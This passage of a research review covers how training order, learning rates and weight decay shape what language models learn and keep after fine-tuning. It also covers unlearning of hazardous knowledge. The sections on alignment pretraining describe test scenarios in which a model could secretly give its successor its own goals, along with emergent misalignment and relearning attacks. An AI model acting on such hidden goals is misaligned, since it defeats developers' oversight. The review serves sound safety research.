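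Yamaguchi and colleagues also question Hu and colleagues' view that brackets prepare a model for grammar. Across 12 combinations of model size and training data, brackets always improved the average ability to repeat a list from earlier in a passage, but produced a stable improvement in grammar in only one. This suggests that brackets improve retrieval, though probably not by making an induction circuit form earlier. The bracket model in the reset experiment had no such circuit after its first stage, and any baseline would have formed one long before 100 billion tokens.

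### Forgetting the first task

Stern and colleagues argue that pre-pretraining may fail because models forget what it taught them. They gave some models a single vocabulary for both stages so that they could keep testing these models on the first-stage data. The models began to get worse at predicting brackets, automata and computer code as soon as training switched to text. The decline on code is the most informative, because code comments and variable names contain many ordinary words that also appear in the text. Mixing first-stage data into every batch prevented the decline but did not clearly make the models better at predicting text.

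A model can lose the ability to do its first task but keep a mechanism it learned from that task. When Fittschen and colleagues discarded the embeddings and output matrix, the model immediately became unable to predict its first-stage data, but its copying circuit remained useful. So rising loss on brackets or code does not show that the model has erased what it learned from them, and Stern and colleagues did not test relearning.

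In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) report a benefit that outlasted the change of task. They first trained small models to follow a series of instructions that add items to a stack or remove the top one, then to list what was left. After ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, these models were better at questions that require several dependent steps, by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. They were no better at predicting text. The advantage on multi-step questions appeared at every point in pretraining that the researchers tested.

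A separate test on a small artificial task, with no text training in between, suggests that the stack stage did more than change the sizes of the weights. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix kept their sizes but removed most of the benefit.

Shinnick and colleagues also varied the timing of the stack stage, inserting it before pretraining, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end. It helped most before pretraining and gave no average benefit at the end. A stage at the end might disrupt what the model has learned from text and leave no time to recover before the test. The stages in the middle left time to recover but still helped less than the first, which suggests that the same training has more influence before the model has learned language.

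## One language or domain before another

In most of those experiments the first stage was a small part of training, but developers also choose the order of much larger bodies of data. A language model may train mostly on general web text at first, then on far more code, mathematics or text in other languages. If the early data take up half of training, they might leave the model worse at learning what follows, as early training on blurred images can do to image classifiers. A larger model might avoid this, because early learning leaves more of its units free.

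Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, define a measure of this harm, primacy sensitivity. They compare two networks of the same size, N. One trains first on the target, meaning the data on which they will test it, and the other trains first on something else. Both then go through an identical second phase that consists mostly of target data. With ℓ for the loss on the target and θ(t) for the weights after t steps,

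Δ(N) = lim(t→∞) [ℓ(θ_other-first(t)) − ℓ(θ_target-first(t))]

The limit matters because a network that will catch up with more training has a primacy sensitivity of zero. No experiment can train forever, so Harwani and Zheng trained until performance on the target seemed to have levelled off.

### Random labels in small image networks

They first measured the gap in networks with two hidden layers, trained on small images of digits, clothing or Japanese characters. The harmful first phase lasted 30,000 steps and used real images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. The second phase lasted 120,000 steps, and every fourth step used a new set of randomly labelled images, so the network was still being trained to memorise. The random labels had their own output layer, so any harm to the target task had to come through the shared hidden layers.

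Narrow networks trained first on random labels ended up less accurate on the real task than equally narrow networks trained on the real labels from the start. The gap shrank sharply with width and almost disappeared in the widest networks.

The harm from training on random labels in the first phase persisted, even though networks of every width had low accuracy on those labels by the end. The low accuracy does not show that later training had erased the labels, because the networks' output layer had since trained on different ones, and Harwani and Zheng did not report a relearning test.

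They did look at which units each phase used. In each hidden layer, they listed the units most active on the randomly labelled images after the first phase (A) and those most active on the target after the second (B), then computed

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If each list has ten units and five appear in both, the overlap is 5/15, or a third. Like the gap, the overlap generally fell as networks became wider. Harwani and Zheng think wide networks learn the target largely with units that weren't used for the random labels, while narrow networks have to reuse units that already do something else. The evidence is a correlation, and it weakens when they count only the very most active units, whose overlap rises again in large networks. Resetting the shared units before the second phase would test the explanation directly.

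### Starting with code, mathematics, German or Finnish

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, each model read either English or one of four alternatives: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three of every four steps used English and the fourth used the alternative. At all three sizes, models that started with an alternative ended with a clearly higher loss on English than those that started with English.

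Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, shows the model some of the later data from the beginning. They pick a sample equal to 10% of the English data. At every step, in both halves of training, a batch from this sample has a 30% chance of replacing the scheduled one. The number of steps stays the same, and the sample also remains in the ordinary English data. In models that started with an alternative, the remedy always lowered the final English loss. It also lowered the loss on a test made up of equal parts English and the alternative. In a separate experiment with small text classifiers, smaller models needed more of this exposure, and the most constrained ones needed a rate of 20% to 30%.

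However, these models differ in how much English they read as well as in when they read it. The published schedule implies these shares of English:

| Training | First half | Second half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Alternative first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Alternative first, with the remedy | 30% | 82.5% | 56.3% |

A model that starts with English therefore trains on 2.3 times as much English as one that starts with code, and the remedy gives the code-first model 50% more English. The remedy also brings the shares of English and code close to equal, which should help on a test made up of equal parts of each.

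The difference in quantity would not matter if the models had trained until their English loss stopped falling. Harwani and Zheng consider their training long enough, but that is doubtful for the largest model. It read about 1.4 billion bytes, or 1.4 tokens per parameter, since each byte counts as one token. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model had 2.9, so the larger models were trained less for their size. The gap at 1 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence that size fails to protect language models.

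Researchers could separate the effect of quantity from that of order by training the code-first model for longer. This would be simple because the learning rate was constant after a short warm-up. At 1 billion parameters, the model would need about 100,000 steps in the second phase, instead of 43,000, to train on as much English as the English-first model did. Any remaining gap would be harder to attribute to a shortage of English.

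One of their additional experiments does give evidence that timing matters. Models with 100 million parameters trained only on English in the first half and only on one of the alternatives in the second. The remedy here was to mix some of the alternative into the first half, which cut English from 50% to 35% of all training. The final loss on code and mathematics hardly changed, but the combined loss on those subjects and English fell, so the models must have improved on English despite training on less of it. Early exposure to code or mathematics seems to have helped them retain English through the later training, but it did little to help them learn the new material.

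### A second language

People who meet a second language in early childhood usually master it better than those who start later. Adults who move abroad rarely lose their first language, whereas young children can lose theirs completely. Some researchers attribute these effects to a biological programme and others to learning itself, which would leave the brain committed to the first language. If learning alone were enough, language models should show the same pattern. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), using GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words. They kept the amount of each language equal.

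Each model had about 130 million parameters and trained on 600 million tokens in each of two languages, making six passes over the data. Some models finished training on German or Finnish before starting English, while others alternated between the two languages from the start. The models that learned English second were slightly better at it than those that alternated, which is the opposite of the human pattern. When the researchers increased training to 48 passes per language, the two groups did about equally well, so even a long first stage in another language had not closed a critical period for learning English.

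Also unlike people, the models lost nearly all their ability to predict text in their first language, English, when they were then trained on German or Finnish. Continuing to mix in English prevented the loss. Scores fell less on English comprehension tasks, for which the researchers fine-tuned the models in English, than on a grammar test, for which they did not. Some of the English may therefore have been suppressed and come back quickly during fine-tuning, but the researchers did not compare these models with one that had never learned English.

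The researchers could create a critical period artificially. After the first language, they added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_second + λR

R grows as the weights move away from their values at the end of training on the first language. It grows fastest for the weights that most affect predictions in that language, as measured by Fisher information. The larger λ is, the less the model can change. At a setting that balanced the two languages, the models showed both human effects together, keeping much of the first language and learning the second much less well. Training for longer did not help.

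This is good evidence that learning one language does not necessarily prevent a network from learning another well, but the comparison favours the models that learned English last. They could lose their German without penalty, while the mixed models were trained to perform well in both languages. Models trained only on English did best, but they saw twice as much English, so their lead does not show that German or Finnish did harm. The researchers also restarted the learning rate and the optimiser when the second language began. They acknowledge that this may have restored plasticity artificially, much as Pawlak's restart did for image classifiers.

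Which language came first made little difference. In a further experiment with 11 first stages and 100 million tokens per language, models that started with a language less closely related to English were slightly worse at predicting English text. Grammar scores did not follow this pattern, and models that started with the programming language Java did better on grammar than most of those that started with a human language.

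Constantinescu and colleagues measured performance, not internal activity. Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, have begun to compare the activity of a two-layer model before and after it learns German or Finnish. The two languages differed more in the second layer than in the first, but this result comes from only one training run per condition and 20 test sentences per language.

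### The same text in four orders

A stricter test of order keeps all the training text and only rearranges it. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) did this with Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the text by the age at which people usually learn its words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of its verbs. They trained a fourth set of models on the text in random order.

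To compare how training went, they computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a small number of recurring states. When they used five states for the 14-million-parameter runs, the models went through the same sequence of states in all four text orders. The order changed only how long the models stayed in each state. This is evidence against the idea that a different start leads to a wholly different course of training, but such coarse statistics would not show whether the models had formed different circuits.

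Some abilities did depend on the order. Averaged over the model sizes, sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one type of "wh" question by about nine percentage points. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on quantifiers such as "at least" by about 14 points. Sorting by verb variety from high to low lost much of the advantage of sorting from low to high.

These differences cannot come from the amount of each kind of text, since all the models trained on the same samples. They may have little to do with difficulty, because sorting also grouped the text by source. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put much of the code early and many web pages late. The differences could also reflect what the models trained on last rather than first.

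The order of the training data mattered less in larger models. In models with up to 160 million parameters, random order led a few directions to dominate the output matrix late in training, and the loss rose again. The sorted orders largely avoided this. At 410 million parameters, the difference had almost disappeared, and there was no longer an improvement on "wh" questions. A model with 1 billion parameters was trained only in random order and in order of verb variety, and the differences between the two were smaller than in the small models.

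### Eight languages in rotation

In all these experiments, the data changes only once or a few times. A model updated for years would go through many changes, and harm too small to notice after one might build up. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. The eight models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the embeddings.

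After each cycle, the researchers made a copy of the model, trained it on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then threw the copy away. Vietnamese was therefore always new to the model. They measured the area under the loss curve during this test, which is smaller if the model learns faster, and compared it with the result after the first cycle:

change = 100 × (area after cycle k / area after cycle 1 − 1)

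A change of +1% means the average loss over the Vietnamese training was 1% higher than after the first cycle. The researchers reset the optimiser and restarted its learning rate for every language, so any deterioration must be in the weights.

Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to deteriorate straight after the first cycle. Larger models improved at first, because what they learned from the other languages helped with Vietnamese, and deteriorated later. The model with 83 million parameters reached its turning point after the seventh cycle. The researchers fitted a formula to the turning points,

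T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning starts to get worse. For 314 million parameters, this gives about 138 blocks, or 17 cycles. Doubling the size of a model multiplies T by 2^0.8269, or about 1.8, so size delays the deterioration but does not prevent it.

The effect was small. The largest model improved by at most just over 1.5%, and the one with 53 million parameters by at most 0.5%. Some languages help more with Vietnamese than others, which often hid the deterioration, so the researchers had to smooth their curves and use only tests that followed Russian, Chinese or German to locate the turning points. Two of the eight models lay well off the fitted line. The baseline was the same model after one cycle, so the results do not show that a fresh network would have learned Vietnamese faster.

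Long training can reduce plasticity even without abrupt changes of language, at least in small models. The researchers trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these also became worse at learning Vietnamese. The model with 27 million parameters fell back to its initial level after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it was trained on one language at a time.

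Nobody knows which changes in the weights cause learning to deteriorate. Average weight size tended to grow, but in the model with 106 million parameters it fell for 12 cycles after the deterioration had begun. In some models, nearly a whole layer of units became almost inactive, while in others attention heads spread their attention over all tokens or fixed it on very few. No measure tracked the deterioration in every model. Methods such as shrink-and-perturb might help, but the researchers did not test them.

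### Longer pretraining and worse fine-tuning

Long training on one body of data can also harm larger models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on science questions. It did about as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a model with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

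They traced the problem to a growing sensitivity of the weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, it worsened predictions more in models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models. Up to a point, longer pretraining still helped, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Past that point, the damage from fine-tuning outweighed the improvement. A lower learning rate reduced the damage but could also stop the model from learning the new task well.

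A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why late learning is fragile. Suppose a linear network represents a property of strength s as the product of two weights, each equal to √s. Learning the property removes an error of s². Adding noise of variance γ² to both weights then increases the expected error by 2sγ², because each weight multiplies the noise in the other. Learning the property therefore reduces the noisy network's expected error only if s is greater than 2γ². With γ² = 0.1, a property of strength 1 removes an error of 1 and adds 0.2, while one of strength 0.1 removes 0.01 and adds 0.02. Such networks learn the strongest properties first, so once only properties weaker than 2γ² remain, learning each new one increases the noisy network's expected error.

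Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that their formula agrees with these results. It puts the turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion, though the second figure extends the formula to a model 22 times as large as any they trained. If the formula held at that size, it would matter in practice, since developers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The two papers also measure different things. The Vietnamese test measures how slowly a model learns, while most of the harm in overtraining comes from how easily fine-tuning damages what the model already knows.

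### The learning rate at the end of pretraining

Overtraining may be caused by a falling learning rate rather than by the number of tokens. Most developers lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, so later checkpoints have also trained at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this makes the model more fragile. For a loss of hθ²/2, where h is the curvature, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots the minimum and ends up further away. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore keeps training out of regions with a curvature above 20, while a rate of 0.01 raises the limit to 200. Once the rate has fallen, the model can settle in a narrow valley, and the larger steps of fine-tuning may move it out again.

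The theory applies only loosely to language models, which use other optimisers, so Rofin and colleagues looked at two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant, then rose steeply when the rate fell. In one of the models, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues say this does not strictly prove causation.

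Springer and colleagues' small models were more sensitive after longer training even though the learning rate always ended at zero, so a difference in the final rate cannot explain that result. But the longer runs included more steps at low rates, which might have given the curvature more time to grow.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, either lowering the learning rate in one of several usual ways or keeping it constant after the warm-up. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model with the constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best of the others on a set of standard tests. After fine-tuning, it scored 1.1 points above the best of them on a different set. The smaller model with the constant rate scored 1.7 points below the best of the others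 before fine-tuning and 0.3 points above after it. Yano and colleagues searched for the best fine-tuning rate for each model, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the reversal.

### Weight decay and adaptability

Stronger weight decay can produce a similar reversal. Language model developers commonly set it to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, mostly in reasoning and language understanding. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 140 tokens per parameter rather than the usual 20, had a pretraining loss of 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. Yet both higher values gave better results on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning, and 0.3 gave the best. For models trained on 20 tokens per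 parameter, the best value for later reasoning was 1.0, at least as high as the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

Han and colleagues measured plasticity by the final score on the new task, so their models may have scored higher because they began fine-tuning with more useful representations, not because they could change more easily. Results from linear probes support this possibility. Before any fine-tuning, the probes identified the topic of a news article or the mood of a film review more accurately when the model had been trained with stronger weight decay.

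Stronger weight decay also narrowed the gap between a model's loss on its training text and its loss on new text. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model kept less of what was specific to its training examples. Forgetting such details may help a model adapt, but they did not test this separately from the other changes. They also found that the best weight decay was lower for the model trained longer, and they warn that for very large models trained for much longer, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the gain in adaptability.

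## What fine-tuning leaves of pretraining

Developers usually put a pretrained language model through post-training before they release it. These later stages turn the model into an assistant and use much less data than pretraining. Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving most of what it learned in pretraining intact. When developers use post-training to remove an unwanted ability, they may therefore only hide it, and it may come back.

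### A wrapper around a counting skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this with tasks whose correct procedure they knew. In one task, a small transformer read strings of letters from an artificial grammar and counted how often a given letter occurred. During pretraining, the letter to count was a in 99.9% of the counting examples and b in 0.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b, with a learning rate a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining average.

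In much of the fine-tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model that could already count a could take a shortcut and add one to that count. The fine-tuned models did well on strings with this pattern and badly on strings without it, which suggests that they used the shortcut. Their accuracy at the original task of counting a collapsed.

After fine-tuning, the model still had the ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues searched for the neurons whose removal most improved this counting. In the model fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill and made the model correspondingly worse at counting b's. Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the model's activity. The researchers use the term "wrapper" for the small part that fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning had stopped the model from giving the number of a's as its answer,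 but the model still used that number as a step in counting b's.

The relearning results were more mixed. As a baseline, a network that had learned to count b took 4,500 steps to learn to count a. Models with plenty of practice at both letters in pretraining relearned to count a within 100 to 1,000 steps, very roughly 80% fewer than the baseline or better. But the models with almost no practice at b, in which pruning had exposed the wrapper, needed about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer. Gradient descent can evidently be slow to undo a change that a researcher can reverse by deleting a dozen neurons, which is another reason not to treat slow relearning as evidence of erasure.

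The evidence for a wrapper was also weaker at the higher learning rate, where probes read the number of a's less well in the models with little practice at b. Similarly, in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, larger steps shortened how long a suppressed representation lasted.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One fine-tuning method brought the share of stories with a twist down to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen any. After 30 steps of retraining at the higher learning rate, the share was 56% in the fine-tuned model and 31% in the model that had never seen twists. After 300 steps, it was 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps, the fine-tuned model was no longer ahead. Each percentage may come from only 16 stories, since nearly all are multiples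 of one sixteenth, but the other fine-tuned models also relearned faster at first.

### The same question in larger models

Later work on large models mostly supports the idea that fine-tuning keeps what a model learned in pretraining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough to turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and that the largest changes are in stylistic words. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, found that the later layers of a fine-tuned model can still process the earlier model's internal activity, and that the fine-tuned model then tends to behave like the earlier one.

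Probes trained on a pretrained model can also keep working after fine-tuning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied the same probes to two models derived from each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger one. The direction that separates the two kinds of request had turned by 17° to 35°, yet the probes worked about as well as before. A turn of this size has little effect because, if a direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a fixed probe keeps cos θ of the distance between the two groups, or 87% at 30°. It is less certain what the probes detect, because on a second set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that only sounded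 harmful.

The wrapper account has limits. Tsatsos cites a finding by Nguyen and colleagues that some post-training methods give a model a distinct mechanism for refusing requests, so post-training can create new mechanisms. It can also add a lot of information. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program must be to bring a model to a given score. Pretraining made strong scores reachable with much shorter programs, but on school mathematics a 3-billion-parameter model reached its best score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per weight, although the tested methods may have missed a shorter program.

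### Pretraining on text about AI

If post-training leaves most of a pretrained model in place, models pretrained differently should still differ afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with text about how AI systems behave. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were each pretrained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents in which AI systems face a difficult choice. In one model's documents the AI systems act as their developers intend (aligned), and in the other's they act against those intentions (misaligned).

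The test questions describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. The researchers then gave every model the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations, followed by 270,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. They also made versions in which the artificial documents appeared only in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining and totaled about a tenth as many tokens. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions whose situations the documents covered. After post-training, this share depended on how the prompt described the model's role.

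| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After, no role given | After, "AI assistant" | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Extra aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Extra aligned, at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Extra misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
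| Extra misaligned, at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

Before post-training, the model with aligned documents throughout was 35.5 percentage points below the ordinary model. Afterwards it was 21.7 to 28.6 points below, so between 61% and 81% of the difference survived. A similar share, 58% to 87%, survived on 1,503 other questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, so the model had not merely memorised answers to particular situations. Filtering made a smaller difference, and 30% to 70% of it survived.

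Documents at the end of pretraining had the largest effect on the pretrained models, but post-training removed more of that effect than of the effect of earlier documents. The late misaligned documents raised the rate by 28.8 points, and only 23% to 38% of that increase remained after post-training.

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining was slightly worse than the ordinary one before post-training but clearly better after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many documents about bad behaviour gives a model a clearer representation of it, which post-training can more easily reuse to make the model avoid that behaviour. But they did not examine the models' internals, and they trained only one model on each mixture. This model also became much less misaligned early in the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, even though the share of misaligned documents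 stayed the same. Nobody has explained that drop, so the reversal may be peculiar to this run.

The researchers then fine-tuned the post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rates stayed close to their levels after post-training and did not drift back towards those of the pretrained models. This is evidence against the idea that post-training adds a wrapper that any further training removes. It does not show that post-training had erased the earlier tendencies, because the Python code did not require them, whereas Jain and colleagues retrained their models on the skill that had gone missing.

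Choosing between two written options is also a crude measure of how a model would act. And pretraining does not affect everything that happens later. Tice and colleagues found that the aligned documents did not protect a model from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly reports that, in an artificial setting, changing the mix of pretraining data had little effect on how far misbehaviour learned on an easy task spread to other tasks.

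### Equal scores, unequal retention

Pretraining can also affect how long a skill from post-training lasts. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages. In one series of experiments, they trained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on text about music until its loss on music stopped falling, and finally on 200 million tokens about chemistry. They varied how much of the music text they mixed into the first stage.

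Seeing more of the music text early in training made almost no difference to the models' loss on music immediately after the music stage. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more of it early predicted music better. A developer who tested the models before the chemistry stage would have judged them equal.

The models with early exposure had also read more about music in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second comparison in which every model read the same music text once, but the split between pretraining and the second stage varied. Saving all the text for the second stage gave the lowest loss on music right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave the lowest loss after the models had gone on to train on chemistry. The researchers think the best split lies between the two extremes but don't give a single best share.

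Early exposure gave models with 1 billion parameters the same advantage when the second stage was music. When the second stage was FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, early exposure did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping what the model learned from FLAN and learning the next skill, though it did help the model keep its ability to predict web text. The trade-off did improve when a broader and more recent set of instructions replaced FLAN.

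To explain the advantage, Feng and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear network like those used to study critical periods. Some of its features are used in every stage but need different strengths for different data. Others are specialised, and only the music text activates them. As in the two-pathway model, a feature grows in proportion to its current strength, so one that is at zero when the music stage begins stays at zero. If pretraining included no music, the network has to learn music by changing the shared features, and the chemistry stage then changes them back. Early exposure to music gives the specialised features some initial strength, so they can grow during the music stage, and the chemistry stage doesn't change them because chemistry text never activates them.

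Suppose the best strength for a shared feature is 1 on web text and chemistry but 2 on music, and the best strength for a specialised feature on music is 0.4. The loss on music is the sum of the squared errors. In a network without early exposure to music, training on music moves the shared feature to 2 but leaves the specialised one at 0, so the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. A network with early exposure already has the specialised feature at 0.4 and reaches the same loss when the shared feature gets to 1.6. Training on chemistry then returns the shared feature to 1 in both networks. The loss on music rises to 1.16 in the network without early exposure, but only to 1.00 in the network with it.

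The theory fits the measured losses, but Feng and colleagues did not look for specialised features inside their language models. The theory also leaves out weight decay, which would slowly shrink any feature that the last stage doesn't use. The researchers did find a related pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. After further training on chemistry, the model forgot less of the instruction data that it had already predicted well before post-training. Among examples that it predicted equally well just before the chemistry stage, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones.

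Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, also found differences that tests after fine-tuning do not detect, but in their experiments the text responsible for the differences had to come last. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different set of 500 million tokens. After identical fine-tuning on instructions, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Training on preference pairs then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24.0 in the copy trained on safety text. When they trained models on both kinds of text, in either order, this protection against losing refusals depended on the safety text coming second.

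The two results may be compatible. Feng and colleagues spread their early data throughout pretraining and used the same data again in the next stage, while Lu and colleagues used a single block of safety text that differed from the later fine-tuning data. The effect of a short block may fade during later training. The effect of Lu and colleagues' block also depended on how much training came before it. The same 500 million tokens made almost no difference to a model already trained on about 4 trillion.

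### A trace of training order

Fine-tuning can also leave a trace of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf", and split the people into six groups, which the model learned one after another. Then they asked the model what each name meant, a question not used in training, and recorded the model's activity.

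A linear probe could distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, including names the researchers had not used to fit it. The average activity for each of the six groups lay along one direction in the order of training. Probes did no better than chance when the model had learned all the groups mixed together from the start. Differences in the size of the activity or in the model's confidence did not fully explain the result.

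The direction mainly reflects how recently the model saw a name, not when it first did. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the recent end. More training on a group also moved it toward that end. But recency doesn't fully explain the order, which survived 30 further passes through all the groups mixed together. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 63%, so the trace was weak for any single name. The researchers suggest that the distinction survived because it did not interfere with the task. They also trained without weight decay, which might have gradually removed it.

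This trace is little evidence of whether the facts themselves are still stored. Even if the model had entirely forgotten the first group, a probe could still tell that group's names from recent ones, because they would look like names the model had never seen. Along one direction, the first group did become indistinguishable from groups the model had not yet seen. Along another it remained distinct, so the model had retained something about those names, though possibly only familiarity with them. Zhou's relearning experiment controlled for familiarity, but this one did not.

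The mixed training taught the model every group's facts equally, but probes could still partly recover the old training order. The trace can therefore persist without any difference in how recently the model was trained on the facts. It was much weaker for particular questions than for names. When every name appeared in both of two stages but with different questions in each, probes identified the stage that had contained a given question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed that signal completely.

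## Removing hazardous knowledge compared with never teaching it

A language model can learn things from its pretraining text that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Fine-tuning leaves most of what the model learned in pretraining in place, which is a problem for developers who want to remove this knowledge. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies and anyone can train the model further, so any removal has to survive more training.

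The standard for successful unlearning is a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benign Relearning*). Retraining is a good reference because the new network never learned the material, so none of it can remain hidden there. But retraining is very expensive, because the developer has to find the unwanted text among hundreds of millions of documents and then pay for pretraining again. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add that a developer who wants one version for trusted virologists and another for the public would need a separate training run for each.

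A model can give the same answers as one retrained without the hazardous material and still retain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's output probabilities until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. The bilingual model's Korean had therefore been suppressed rather than removed, although its outputs did not show this.

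Relearning tests need the retrained model as a baseline too. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) applied five unlearning methods to classifiers of handwritten digits to remove the digit 3. When only the last layer was refitted, the unlearned networks recognised 3s 97% to 98% of the time. Networks retrained from scratch without 3s scored 95% on the same test, because features learned from the other digits are almost sufficient. The unlearned networks' high scores therefore don't prove that they had kept the digit. A different test, which used a linear map to translate each network's activity into that of the original network, did separate the two groups. Accuracy on 3s was then 59% for the retrained networks and 84% to 97% for the unlearned ones.

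### Two ways to unlearn

One family of methods raises the loss on the unwanted text while keeping it low on other text:

L = −L_unwanted + L_other

Raising the loss by gradient descent on its negative is called gradient ascent. If the model gives the next word a probability p, gradient ascent pushes that word's score down with a force of 1 − p. The force grows as the word becomes less likely, so the process never stops by itself and can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as it succeeds. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss for a text as

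L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log(p/p₀))

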